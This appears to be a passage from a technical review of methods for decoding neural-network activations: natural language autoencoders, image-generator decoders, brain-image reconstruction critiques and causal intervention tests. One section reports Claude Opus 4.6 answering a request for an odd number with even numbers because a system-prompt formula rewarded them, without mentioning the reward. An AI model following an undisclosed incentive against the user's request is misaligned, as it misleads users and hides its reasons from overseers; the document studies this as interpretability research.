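The false claim therefore adds only 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much. A description of a different conversation adds nearly 24 degrees. The reconstruction score is sensitive to a description's subject, somewhat sensitive to its wording, and hardly sensitive to whether a single claim is true.

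The 60.2% may reflect a weak preference for truth in the reconstructor, since random word swaps that didn't deliberately falsify anything left it at chance, between 48% and 51%. This would fit the finding by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that deleting true claims does more damage on average. It would also fit Dingeto's low share of grounded claims, because a small effect will rarely cross the threshold for any single claim.

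Denamganaï's experiment is limited to one NLA and a single token position in each conversation. If a claim in the original description was already false, replacing it with another falsehood shouldn't lower the score, which would push the result towards 50% for reasons unrelated to the reconstructor. The altered claims also all concern the conversation, not what the target model was planning or intending, which is what people most want to learn from an NLA.

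Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't validate claims of that kind. Their example is a description claiming that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the mention of those words alone. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

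They interpret the deletion experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in the same way. False claims about a related subject helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as expected if words score higher the closer they are to the right subject. True claims do best because they are usually the closest. Denamganaï's angles support this interpretation, since one false word in an otherwise accurate description barely changes the result.

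One objection is that claims about the model's thinking can affect reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that a "reward" became a "penalty", the rebuilt activation changed enough to steer the target model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that the edit shows only that the word picks out a different state. The state might be a belief about what will be rewarded, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the reconstruction score would be the same in each case.

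Their argument doesn't show that such claims are false, and an activation that encodes a plan could well lead a verbalizer to mention one. But the score is weak evidence for these claims, and the verbalizer's training also encourages them. During the warm start, it learned to imitate guesses that Claude wrote, from the text alone, about what a language model must be thinking.

A completely true description can identify an internal state without explaining it. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and first works out that the state is Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model got from the question to the answer. Šekrst and Geld point out that both phrases would get the same score if the reconstructor recovers only Texas.

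## Image generators as decoders

An image generator has to give every pixel a colour, so it can't leave out a detail the way a verbalizer can. If an activation doesn't specify part of the picture, the generator fills in that part from its prior. The invented parts are hard to spot when the generator is good, because they look as sharp as the rest.

### Why a sharp picture contains invented detail

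Many image generators are *diffusion models*, networks that turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. To train one, researchers add noise to real pictures and have the network predict the noise. They can *condition* the network on a target model by also giving it the target model's activation for the same picture. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) does this with activations of 2,048 numbers from image-recognition networks. Its generator, RCDM, compresses each activation to 512 numbers and feeds these into every block of the diffusion model. The activation makes the noise easier to predict, so the generator learns to use it. Where the activation doesn't help, the generator relies on what it has learned about pictures in general.

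Suppose an activation records that a picture shows a dog but not the colour of its ears. In the training pictures, half of the dogs have black ears (0) and half have white ones (1). A decoder that minimises the squared error of each pixel paints the ears grey (0.5), because this gives an average error of 0.25, whereas always choosing black would give 0.5. A diffusion model paints the ears black in about half of its pictures and white in the others. These pictures look more realistic than the grey version, but their ear colour does not come from the activation. The grey version at least shows a viewer that the colour was uncertain.

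A generator has to make many such choices. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, 96 times as many as the activation. A network that only has to recognise objects need not preserve most of those values.

### Weaker and stronger priors

Before these generators existed, researchers searched for pictures that matched an activation. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used this approach to find out how much of an image they could rebuild from its encoding. If f is the target network and h the activation, such a search changes a picture x to minimise

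‖f(x) − h‖² + λ R(x)

The first term measures how badly the picture's activation fits h. R(x) penalises pictures that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too sharply, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. With λ at zero, the search may return a picture that produces the right activation but looks like noise to a person. With a very large λ, it returns a smooth picture that fits the activation badly. A follow-up paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015), calls a natural-looking picture with the required activation a "natural pre-image". It reports that several layers of image networks retain photographically accurate information.

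Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to produce the picture directly, so the prior is in that network's weights instead of a formula. They recovered colours and rough contours even from the target network's class probabilities, which rate how likely each category is. Small differences among the many low probabilities may carry information about colour. But the inverter could also be recovering only the category and filling in its usual colours, such as yellow for a lemon. A picture of a green lemon would be a better test, because the usual colour would be wrong.

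Even before training, a generator whose layers combine neighbouring pixels can produce smooth, structured pictures more easily than noise. Researchers call this effect the *deep image prior*. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024), a study of brain decoding, also compared priors of different strengths by rebuilding pictures from the layers of VGG19, a 19-layer image network. Adjusting the pixels directly gave reasonable results up to about the 11th layer. A weak prior, which contained information about image structure but not about natural images, extended this to the 13th. A generator trained on natural images reached the 15th.

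Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that high layers preserve much of the picture. But the activations were the same in all three tests, so the improvement from the 11th layer to the 15th came from the prior. A prior can improve a reconstruction by ruling out unnatural pictures that fit the activations. It can also add typical details, which are correct only if the original picture was typical.

Researchers can also search for the image that most excites a single unit of a network, a method called *activation maximisation*. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) questions the reliability of the resulting images, known as feature visualisations. One reason for caution is that the search can end at an image unlike anything the network normally receives.

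### Drawing many pictures from one activation

RCDM starts from random noise, so it generates a different picture each time, even from the same activation. Bordes and colleagues use this variation as a test by comparing several pictures generated from one activation. Features that stay constant across the pictures may be encoded in the activation, while the generator probably filled in those that vary.

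Bordes and colleagues mainly studied self-supervised networks, which are trained on unlabelled pictures to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. After training, researchers usually discard the last part of the network, the *projector*, and keep the rest, the *backbone*. Many researchers believed that the backbone was also insensitive to the alterations. But pictures generated from the backbone's activations varied little and kept the pose and size of the animal in the original. When Bordes and colleagues changed the original's scale, removed its colour or recoloured its background, the generated pictures changed too. Pictures generated from the projector varied much more. Linear probes gave a similar result, recognising the object about ten percentage points more often from the backbone than from the projector.

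Bordes and colleagues also passed each generated picture back through the target network and checked where the original ranked among that picture's nearest matches. The original's average rank was 1.00 for a self-supervised network called Dino, where 1 is perfect, and 5.65 for a network trained with labels. This check has the same weakness as an NLA's reconstruction score, because an invented background does not worsen the rank if the target network ignores backgrounds.

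An experiment with *adversarial examples* gives better evidence that RCDM reads the target network. These are pictures with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network misclassify them. Bordes and colleagues altered a picture of a dog in this way, and RCDM drew a lion from the activation of a network trained with labels. The altered picture still looked like a dog to a person, so a decoder that recovered only its visible content would have drawn a dog. RCDM kept drawing dogs from the activations of self-supervised networks until the alteration became visible.

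### Counting pictures

Suppose an activation encodes only that a picture shows a dog facing left. Two generators each draw 20 pictures from it. One has a broad prior because half of the dogs in its training pictures are on grass, and the other has a narrow prior because 95% of the dogs in its own training pictures are. For comparison, each generator also draws one picture from each of 20 other dogs' activations. The table gives the expected number of pictures with each feature.

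| Feature | Broad prior, this dog | Broad prior, other dogs | Narrow prior, this dog | Narrow prior, other dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing left | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| On grass | 10 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Red collar | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The repeated-sampling test works with the broad prior, because the direction stays constant while the background and collar vary. With the narrow prior, the grass also looks encoded. Each picture has a 95% chance of showing grass, so there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 do. Drawing more pictures from the same activation would only measure the prior more precisely.

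The activation doubles the number of left-facing dogs but leaves the number on grass unchanged, so it is a mistake to attribute the grass to the activation. This comparison can't show whether the activation encodes "dog", because every picture in it shows one. Testing that would require activations from subjects other than dogs.

If the activation did encode the grass, the narrow generator would draw it in 20 pictures instead of 19, which is too small a difference to notice. A dog on sand would be a more useful test, because a generator that reads the background from the activation would draw sand nearly every time, while one that relies on its prior would rarely draw it. The informative cases are the ones that the prior gets wrong, as with the shuffled facts in PersonaQA.

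*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) describes a narrow prior by the number of outputs a generator can effectively reach. In its example, viewers assume a convincing match is one of a million possible pictures, but the generator produces only about 50 kinds. The match is then 20,000 times weaker as evidence than it seems, a difference of 14.3 bits. If a researcher also makes 20 attempts and reports the best, the chance of a convincing match by luck is 33%, and the match provides only 1.4 bits of evidence. Higher resolution makes this worse because it increases the number of pictures viewers imagine without increasing the number the generator can reach.

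### Realistic pictures from brain activity

Those figures are only illustrative, but research on the human brain provides a real case. In several methods, researchers scan a person's brain while the person looks at a photograph, then try to reconstruct what the person saw. A *translator*, often a linear regression, converts the scan into features, and an image generator draws a picture from them.

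Shirakawa and colleagues tested two such methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction by Takagi and Nishimoto and Brain-Diffuser by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both rely partly on features from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The original studies used the Natural Scene Dataset, which has about 30,000 scans per person. Shirakawa and colleagues largely reproduced the results on this dataset. Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and meaning of the photographs, and StableDiffusionReconstruction captured the meaning.

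They then trained and tested both methods on a second dataset, Deeprecon, whose test photographs come from categories missing from its training data. The pictures still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. When people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods again produced realistic pictures that looked nothing like the shapes. An older, simpler method, iCNN, gave faithful results on both datasets.

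The comparison isn't neutral, because the same earlier study introduced both iCNN and Deeprecon. Deeprecon also has only about 8,000 scans per person, which may have hurt the newer methods more. The results on new categories therefore needed a test within the original dataset.

Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the text features of the dataset's photographs and found only about 40 clusters, most of which appeared in both the training and test data. A single word such as "giraffe", "airplane" or "tennis" could describe each cluster. Many test photographs also had nearly the same layout as photographs in the training data.

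They then removed one cluster at a time from the training data, for example all the pictures of skiing, and tested the translator on that cluster. Its accuracy at identifying the correct cluster was often 0%, below the 2.5% expected from random guessing. It did much better when trained on the same amount of data with no cluster excluded. The translator had apparently learned to sort brain activity into categories it had seen in training.

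The mathematics of linear regression explains this. If y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training pictures, the translator's prediction for a new scan is always

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The scan determines only the weights m, so if the training features cover only a few directions, the prediction can't leave those directions, whatever the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse* and suggest that more flexible translators may be even more vulnerable. In simulations, a translator trained on a few clusters never identified a new one, but one trained on enough varied clusters identified new ones as accurately as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so more varied data could realistically solve the problem.

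The generator caused separate errors. In a *recovery check*, Shirakawa and colleagues skipped the brain scan and gave the generator the true features of the original photograph. The text-guided methods produced images with a similar subject but a different appearance, so even a perfect translator would not have recovered what the person saw. In Brain-Diffuser, the CLIP features caused most of the deviation, since images generated from the separate features it uses for its first rough image closely resembled the originals.

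### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each photograph and showed the one most similar to the original. To test the effect of this selection, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the values of each voxel, a small volume of the brain, among the test photographs. This removed any information about which photograph the person had seen. They still obtained convincing pictures by generating five and choosing the best.

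Their evidence here is a set of examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens. If the generator drew at random from 40 equally common clusters, one picture would match the right cluster 2.5% of the time, and at least one of five would match it 12% of the time. With five pictures for each of 200 test photographs, that would still give about 24 matches from which to choose examples for a paper.

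Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the realistic pictures are largely a blend of classification and hallucination. The methods did use information from the brain, since the translator recovered categories from unshuffled scans. Shirakawa and colleagues accept that the pictures can be useful visualisations of that decoded meaning, but they object to treating the rest of each picture as a record of what the person saw.

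To address these failures, they propose testing on categories missing from the training data and on artificial shapes, running the recovery check, and looking for near-duplicates between training and test pictures. Test pictures that have never been online would be better still, because CLIP or the diffusion model may already have learned from public test photographs.

They also warn against relying on *pairwise identification*, a common score that measures how often a reconstruction is closer to the true picture than to another test picture. Suppose that the test set has k equally common categories, and that the decoder distinguishes pictures from different categories with accuracy q but can only guess within a category. Its score is then

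0.5 / k + (1 − 1/k) q

With q = 1, the score is 75% for two categories and 98.75% for 40, even though the decoder recovers only the category. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend harder tests, such as picking the original out of 100 candidates that match it in coarse features like category and brightness.

### Responses and later tests

The selection step changed before the critique appeared. Shirakawa and colleagues note that a later report instead showed three pictures chosen at random from five. *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models* (2023), a follow-up to StableDiffusionReconstruction, reported that its new techniques generally improved accuracy, but not on every measure or for every person.

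As a different control, *BrainBits* (2024) limits how much of the scan can reach the generator by compressing it into a few numbers, then checks how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Reconstructions from 50 numbers were surprisingly similar to those from more than 14,000 voxels. This result fits the claim that the methods use little more than the category, since 50 numbers are more than enough to distinguish 40 clusters. It doesn't prove the claim, because 50 well-chosen numbers can also describe layout and colour.

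In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025), Kamitani, Shirakawa and colleagues make similar criticisms of Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima's study of imagined pictures. They say that the study selected its best examples and used circular measures. When they reconstructed pictures from CLIP features alone, the results differed substantially from the originals. These pictures still scored about 75% on pairwise identification by CLIP features, but were near chance by pixel correlation. The reanalysis is a preprint, and both it and *Phantom Evidence* come from researchers who worked on the original critique, so neither independently confirms it.

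Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) also take up this concern in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of work on imagined pictures. They point out that nobody can observe what a person imagines, so researchers compare the reconstruction with a picture that the person saw earlier and tried to recall. For five decoders, published identification scores were 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones, and the decoders ranked in a different order. Zhang and colleagues propose combining several controls that remove the brain signal into one score of how much a result depends on that signal. One of the controls works within a category, so it could expose a decoder that reads only the category. They have not yet validated the score.

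Other researchers have adopted the stricter tests only in part. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) evaluates its decoder on Deeprecon as well as the Natural Scenes Dataset. But *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) reports that recent studies adding synthetic brain scans to their training data did not test on held-out concepts.

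### Pictures from a language model's activations

Image generators can also decode a model's activations while it processes text. *Unified models* handle text and pictures in one system, so their own image generator can serve as the decoder. *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) introduces the V-Lens, which works like Patchscopes but produces a picture. The V-Lens takes the activation of a word in a question and inserts it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The generator needs no extra training.

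The activation may come from a different layer than the one where they insert it, so they first convert it. Let x be the activation minus its layer's average. The inserted vector is

v = μ + s · Dx / ‖Dx‖

Here μ is the average activation at the insertion layer, and s is the typical distance from that average. D rescales each coordinate to match its usual spread at that layer. Like the conversion in activation oracles, this conversion discards the length of x and keeps only a direction.

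For the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", the V-Lens draws an elephant from the activation over "animal", although "elephant" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Braun and colleagues tried similar questions on three models. The V-Lens drew the unnamed object for 33% of the test questions that the models answered correctly. When the generator received only the word, without its activation, it drew the object for 3%, so the word alone was rarely enough to produce the object.

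Another control keeps the word the same and changes its context. The word "trunk" can end a description of an elephant or of a tree, and a pair of descriptions counts as a success only if both pictures are right. In a second test, a word such as "seal" appears twice in one sentence, once for the animal and once for the wax. Braun and colleagues generate each picture from three random starting points, and at least two must show the right object. To estimate the success rate expected by chance, they randomly swap the two correct answers and rescore the results.

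| Model | Unnamed objects (%) | With swapped answers (%) | Two meanings (%) | With swapped answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 7 | 3 | 62.5 | 31 |
| Show-o2 | 27 | 13 | 75 | 37 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 13 | 7 | 75 | 38 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 20 | 10 | 75 | 38 |

The results for two meanings are convincing for every model, but those for unnamed objects are weaker. BAGEL succeeded on only two of 30 pairs, which could easily be luck (p = 0.25), while Show-o2's eight successes are much less likely to be luck (p = 0.004). The swapped scores are about half of the real ones, which suggests that the pictures in a pair were almost never the wrong way round. When the V-Lens fails, it seems to draw something else or the same object twice.

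These controls show that the picture depends on the activation, but not that the target model had already identified the animal as an elephant. The activation over "animal" might encode only "biggest land animal", and the rest of the network could then determine which animal to draw, as with the dates in the Diana readout. In BAGEL, the activation enters at layer 8 of 28, so many later layers could do this. In Show-o2, it enters at layer 27 of 28, so the elephant more probably came from the activation. A useful text baseline would be to prompt each model to draw "the biggest land animal". If a model drew an elephant as often from this prompt as from an activation inserted at an early layer, the picture would not show when the target model identified the animal.

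Braun and colleagues also asked Show-o2 to copy a sentence while thinking about a bicycle. The activation over the copied word "the" produced a bicycle from all three starting points. It never did when the instruction named a rose or was absent. The copied words were the same each time, so the generator didn't take the bicycle from them. But the instruction contained the word "bicycle", and the activation may just have carried that word forward.

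An object's absence from the image is also hard to interpret. Just before Show-o2 answers, the V-Lens draws the unnamed object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27. The generator can draw all 15 objects from layer 27 when a plain sentence names them, so it isn't generally unable to read that layer. With pronouns, however, the V-Lens misses information that the model has. In "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it.", "it" refers to the sandwich. BAGEL often answers questions about such texts correctly, but in 20 pairs of them, the activation over "it" never produced the right object for both texts.

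## Causal tests: changing the representation and watching the decoder and the model

Researchers can test a readout by changing the activation it was decoded from. If they give the changed activation to the decoder, they learn whether the readout depends on the activation. If they put the changed activation back into the target model and let the model continue, they learn whether the model uses the information the readout describes. A readout can depend on the activation even if the model doesn't use that information.

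### Swapping the activation under a fixed question

Suppose a verbalizer receives an activation from a text about Japan and answers "yen" when asked which currency the country uses. Replacing the activation with a vector of zeros gives a question-only baseline, but a wrong answer would be hard to interpret because the unfamiliar vector may disrupt the verbalizer.

Swapping avoids this problem because the replacement is a real activation, such as one from a text about Switzerland. The researcher can also edit the activation, for instance by subtracting the direction that a probe associates with Japan. An edit is more specific than a swap, but only if the direction isolates the country.

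| Readout after swapping Japan for Switzerland | What it implies |
|---|---|
| "Yen" | The prior or the question determines the answer, or the decoder can't read the difference between the activations |
| "Yen", but "franc" becomes more probable | The activation affects the decoder, but not enough to overcome its prior |
| "Dollar" | The decoder responds to the activation but misreads it |
| "Franc" | The answer depends on the activation, although the decoder may have recovered only "Switzerland" and recalled the currency itself |

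Jakkli and colleagues' test with neutral reasoning fragments is an example of the first outcome. The last outcome is the most encouraging, but it rules out text inversion only if the two activations come from the same text.

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) ran a swap on their own decoder, Concept Lens. Earlier "lens" methods estimate which single tokens an activation makes the model likely to produce later. If the target model is asked to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, it should represent the concept of a black hole before it answers "event horizon". An earlier lens may show only "black". Concept Lens turns these single tokens into whole concepts in two stages.

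In the first stage, the target model receives the prompt and one of the lens's tokens and completes the token into a phrase. This produces a list of candidates, many of which may come from the text and the model's prior. In a separate test without the lens's tokens, the right concept still appeared among the candidates for 43% to 71% of prompts, depending on the model.

The second stage scores each candidate against the activation. Gong and colleagues use a fixed prompt to ask the model to remember the candidate and then tell it that Paris is the capital of France. They record the activations over the sentence about Paris, subtract their usual values and treat the remainder as the candidate's representation. They then convert this representation and the original activation to a common format and score how closely the two point in the same direction. The score doesn't depend on how probable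 the candidate is as a piece of text.

For the swap, Gong and colleagues paired prompts that ask for the same kind of fact about different concepts. They pooled the candidates from both prompts, at most 50 in total, and kept the pool and every candidate's representation fixed. They then scored the pool against either each prompt's own activation or its partner's. The table gives the share of prompts whose correct concept ranked in the top ten.

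| Target model | Pairs | Own activation (%) | Partner's activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 204 | 71.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 | 88.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 124 | 65.3 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 98 | 73.5 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 204 | 61.0 | 4.2 |

A random ordering would put the right concept in the top ten at least 20% of the time. Scores with the partner's activation are lower than that, presumably because it favours the partner's candidates. The ranking therefore depends strongly on the activation. The prior can't explain this, since the candidates were the same in both conditions.

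The swap tests only the scoring stage. Gong and colleagues kept only pairs where the first stage had already proposed both correct concepts, which left 98 to 204 of their 1,200 pairs. They also chose layers where the concepts were easy to read. The two prompts in a pair contain different descriptions, so the activation may carry "gravity" and "light" without the model having worked out "black hole". Those associations could be enough for a good match, because the representation of "black hole" probably includes them too.

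Another comparison keeps a phrase constant and changes the text around it. Concept Lens ranked "humour or irony" third for Llama 3.1 8B when the context made the phrase sarcastic, and 4,930th when the context was sincere. This suggests that the activation over the phrase reflects how the model interpreted it, although it may also carry information about the surrounding words.

### Deleting a property from the target model

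The other question, whether the target model uses a property, became prominent in work on grammar probes in 2020. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2020) found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them. For example, a network that judges whether film reviews are favourable may start from word vectors that distinguish singular from plural nouns, and nothing forces it to discard the distinction. A probe would then find grammatical number in the network's activations even if number never affected its judgments.

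Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a direct test. They delete a property from BERT's activations and measure how much worse BERT becomes at predicting words. To find what to delete, they train a linear classifier to predict the property. If w is a direction that the classifier reads, they subtract the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

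Now w · h′ = 0 for every activation, so the classifier can learn nothing from that direction. They train another classifier on the changed activations, remove its directions too, and repeat this until a new classifier does hardly better than always choosing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicts words from the resulting activations.

Deleting anything from an activation may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, a high figure because its input included the words it had to predict.

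| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Words correct after random removal | Words correct after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.00 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 89.50 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 92.34 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
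| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well from BERT's representations, yet deleting this information made BERT very slightly better at predicting words. Deleting part-of-speech information harmed its predictions far more than random removal did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the harm from deletion (p = 0.871), though six properties are too few to establish much about the correlation.

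A second control supports the result for parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted labels back to BERT as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. With the 12-label version, word-prediction accuracy recovered from 62% to 97%. If the deletion had mainly destroyed other information, restoring the labels shouldn't have helped so much.

The drop from 94% to 7% is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical dependencies. Removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves only 30 dimensions, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the words hidden from BERT, as they are during its training, BERT predicted 4.67% of words correctly after either kind of removal. By their own rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses dependencies.

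When deleting a property doesn't hurt the model's predictions, the result is also hard to interpret. Elazar and colleagues deleted the properties from the last layer, just before BERT predicts a word, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. Their method also removes only what a linear classifier can find, so a nonlinear encoding of the property could survive.

### Replacing one concept with another

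If a model uses a property, deleting that property from its activations should make it do worse, but many other kinds of damage could do the same. Much of the later work replaces the property instead, because the model should then give a specific new answer. Suppose two prompts each describe a country without naming it and ask for its capital. If the model works out the country first, swapping one country for the other in its activations should make it answer with the other capital.

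Gong and colleagues tried this in both directions on their 1,200 pairs of prompts. They left each prompt's text unchanged, but removed the component of its activation that represented its own concept and added the component that represented its partner's. They set the strength of the addition by measuring the partner's activation and did not tune it on the results. Each range in the table covers the same five models as before.

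| Change to the activation | Partner's answer in the top ten (%) | Original answer still in the top ten (%) | Partner's answer in and original out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the concept and add the partner's | 27.6–60.2 | 3.8–31.8 | 15.7–59.0 |
| Only add the partner's concept | 20.1–58.0 | 8.3–48.7 | 6.8–54.9 |
| Only remove the concept | 3.9–5.4 | 30.0–43.2 | 1.0–1.7 |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 1.7–4.8 | 89.6–97.4 | 0.8–1.6 |

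Removing the concept usually pushed the original answer out of the top ten but rarely brought in the partner's answer. From removal alone, it would be hard to tell whether the model had lost the concept or its processing had been disrupted more generally. Adding the partner's concept produced the predicted answer much more often than adding a random direction did, so the model evidently uses these representations.

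The success criterion is loose, because an answer can enter the top ten without becoming the model's choice. The experiment also used concepts that the researchers had assigned to each prompt, even if Concept Lens hadn't reported them. It therefore supports the representations that Concept Lens uses, but it doesn't show that any particular readout was right. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a model might not represent the expected concept when it answers one of their prompts.

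### Steering with an edited description

Researchers can use an NLA to change a representation by editing its English description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description suggested a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". To test this, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description.

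The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each version. If z is the original description and z′ the edited one, the difference between the rebuilt activations is

Δ = ĥ(z′) − ĥ(z)

They then added this difference to the model's real activation h at the line break:

new activation = h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The strength α sets the size of the change relative to the length of h. Using the difference between the two reconstructions disturbs the activation less than inserting the reconstructed activation itself, because errors common to both should mostly cancel.

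The model originally wrote that "his hunger was like a starving rabbit". After the change, one version ended in "a ferocious mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement, using an NLA for the layer where an earlier study had found the planning, reliably produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

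This is evidence that the activation at the line break can influence a word several tokens later. It's weaker evidence that the model was planning a rhyme, because both new endings appear in the edited description. The added vector may make those words more likely wherever the model can use them, which could produce "mouse" even if the model had planned nothing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this problem in a second experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula and almost always gave an even number with it. It never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did.

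The researchers edited the description at the end of the formula so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. They averaged the differences from five descriptions and added the result at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

The edit replaced "reward" with "penalty" and didn't supply the new answer. If the vector had only promoted the words of the edited description, the model would have become more likely to write "penalty". Instead, it switched from even numbers to odd ones. The simplest explanation is that the edit changed how the model represented the reward, which affected its choice of number. This experiment is therefore better evidence that the description captured something the model uses than the rhyme experiment is.

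The change in answers isn't conclusive evidence that the model came to believe in a penalty. The user had asked for an odd number, and the model complied whenever the formula was absent, so an edit that only weakened the representation of the reward would produce the same change. Asking for any number would separate the two explanations, because the model would then have a reason to prefer odd numbers only if it expected a penalty for even ones. An unrelated edit to the same description would also be a stricter control than a random vector.

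Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that small details of the prompt can change whether the model answers with even numbers, and that this behaviour doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

Neither experiment validates the other claims in the same description. The vector Δ depends on what changed between the two versions, and text that stayed the same largely cancels out. The description of the couplet also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a request to fix a poem, neither of which was in the prompt. Both remained in the edited version, and the steering worked anyway. The experiment also can't show which of the edited words mattered, because the researchers changed the animal, its food and the rhyme together. To test another claim, they would need to edit only that claim and predict how the model's behaviour would change as a result.

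### When the map does the work

Causal tests can also have a decoder capacity problem, even though the target model itself has to produce the predicted answer. Researchers still need a map between their hypothesis and the numbers in an activation, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sufficiently powerful map can make the test meaningless.

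One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task records in one variable whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers take the variable's value from one sentence and insert it into another. Replacing "second" with "first" in the example should change the answer to "Kristi". The share of such swaps that produce the algorithm's answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

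The variable may be spread over many numbers, so the researchers need an *alignment map* φ that gathers it in one place. They apply φ to both activations, swap the numbers that are supposed to hold the variable, and apply the inverse of φ to return to the network's format. In a common method, they train a linear φ, with the network's weights fixed, until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts.

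Sutter and colleagues ask what happens if φ can be any reversible function. They prove that a perfect map then exists between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
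5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that φ can identify the input from the activation. φ can then compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and the third assumption guarantees that some activation makes the network give that output. The network passes the test even if its own computation is nothing like the algorithm. Pimentel and colleagues made essentially the same assumption about BERT and similarly found that unlimited capacity removes any difference between what a network has computed and what someone could compute from its activations.

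The theorem's fifth assumption limits it to networks that solve the task, so the evidence about networks that can't solve it comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learned to pick the right name. With a non-linear map, the algorithm could be aligned with models of every size. The accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights. Surprisingly, it was somewhat lower for the small models after full training.

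In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of a linear map followed the model's performance much more closely. Sutter and colleagues can't formally justify concluding from this that the model stores the variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have learned part of the task too.

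A perfect map may exist without being learnable from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names absent from the training data, accuracy was low, so the maps had apparently learned something specific to the training names. Testing on new names catches some of these false successes, much as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks expose probes that memorise words. In a different task, one hypothesis stayed at about 50% accuracy even with the non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity.

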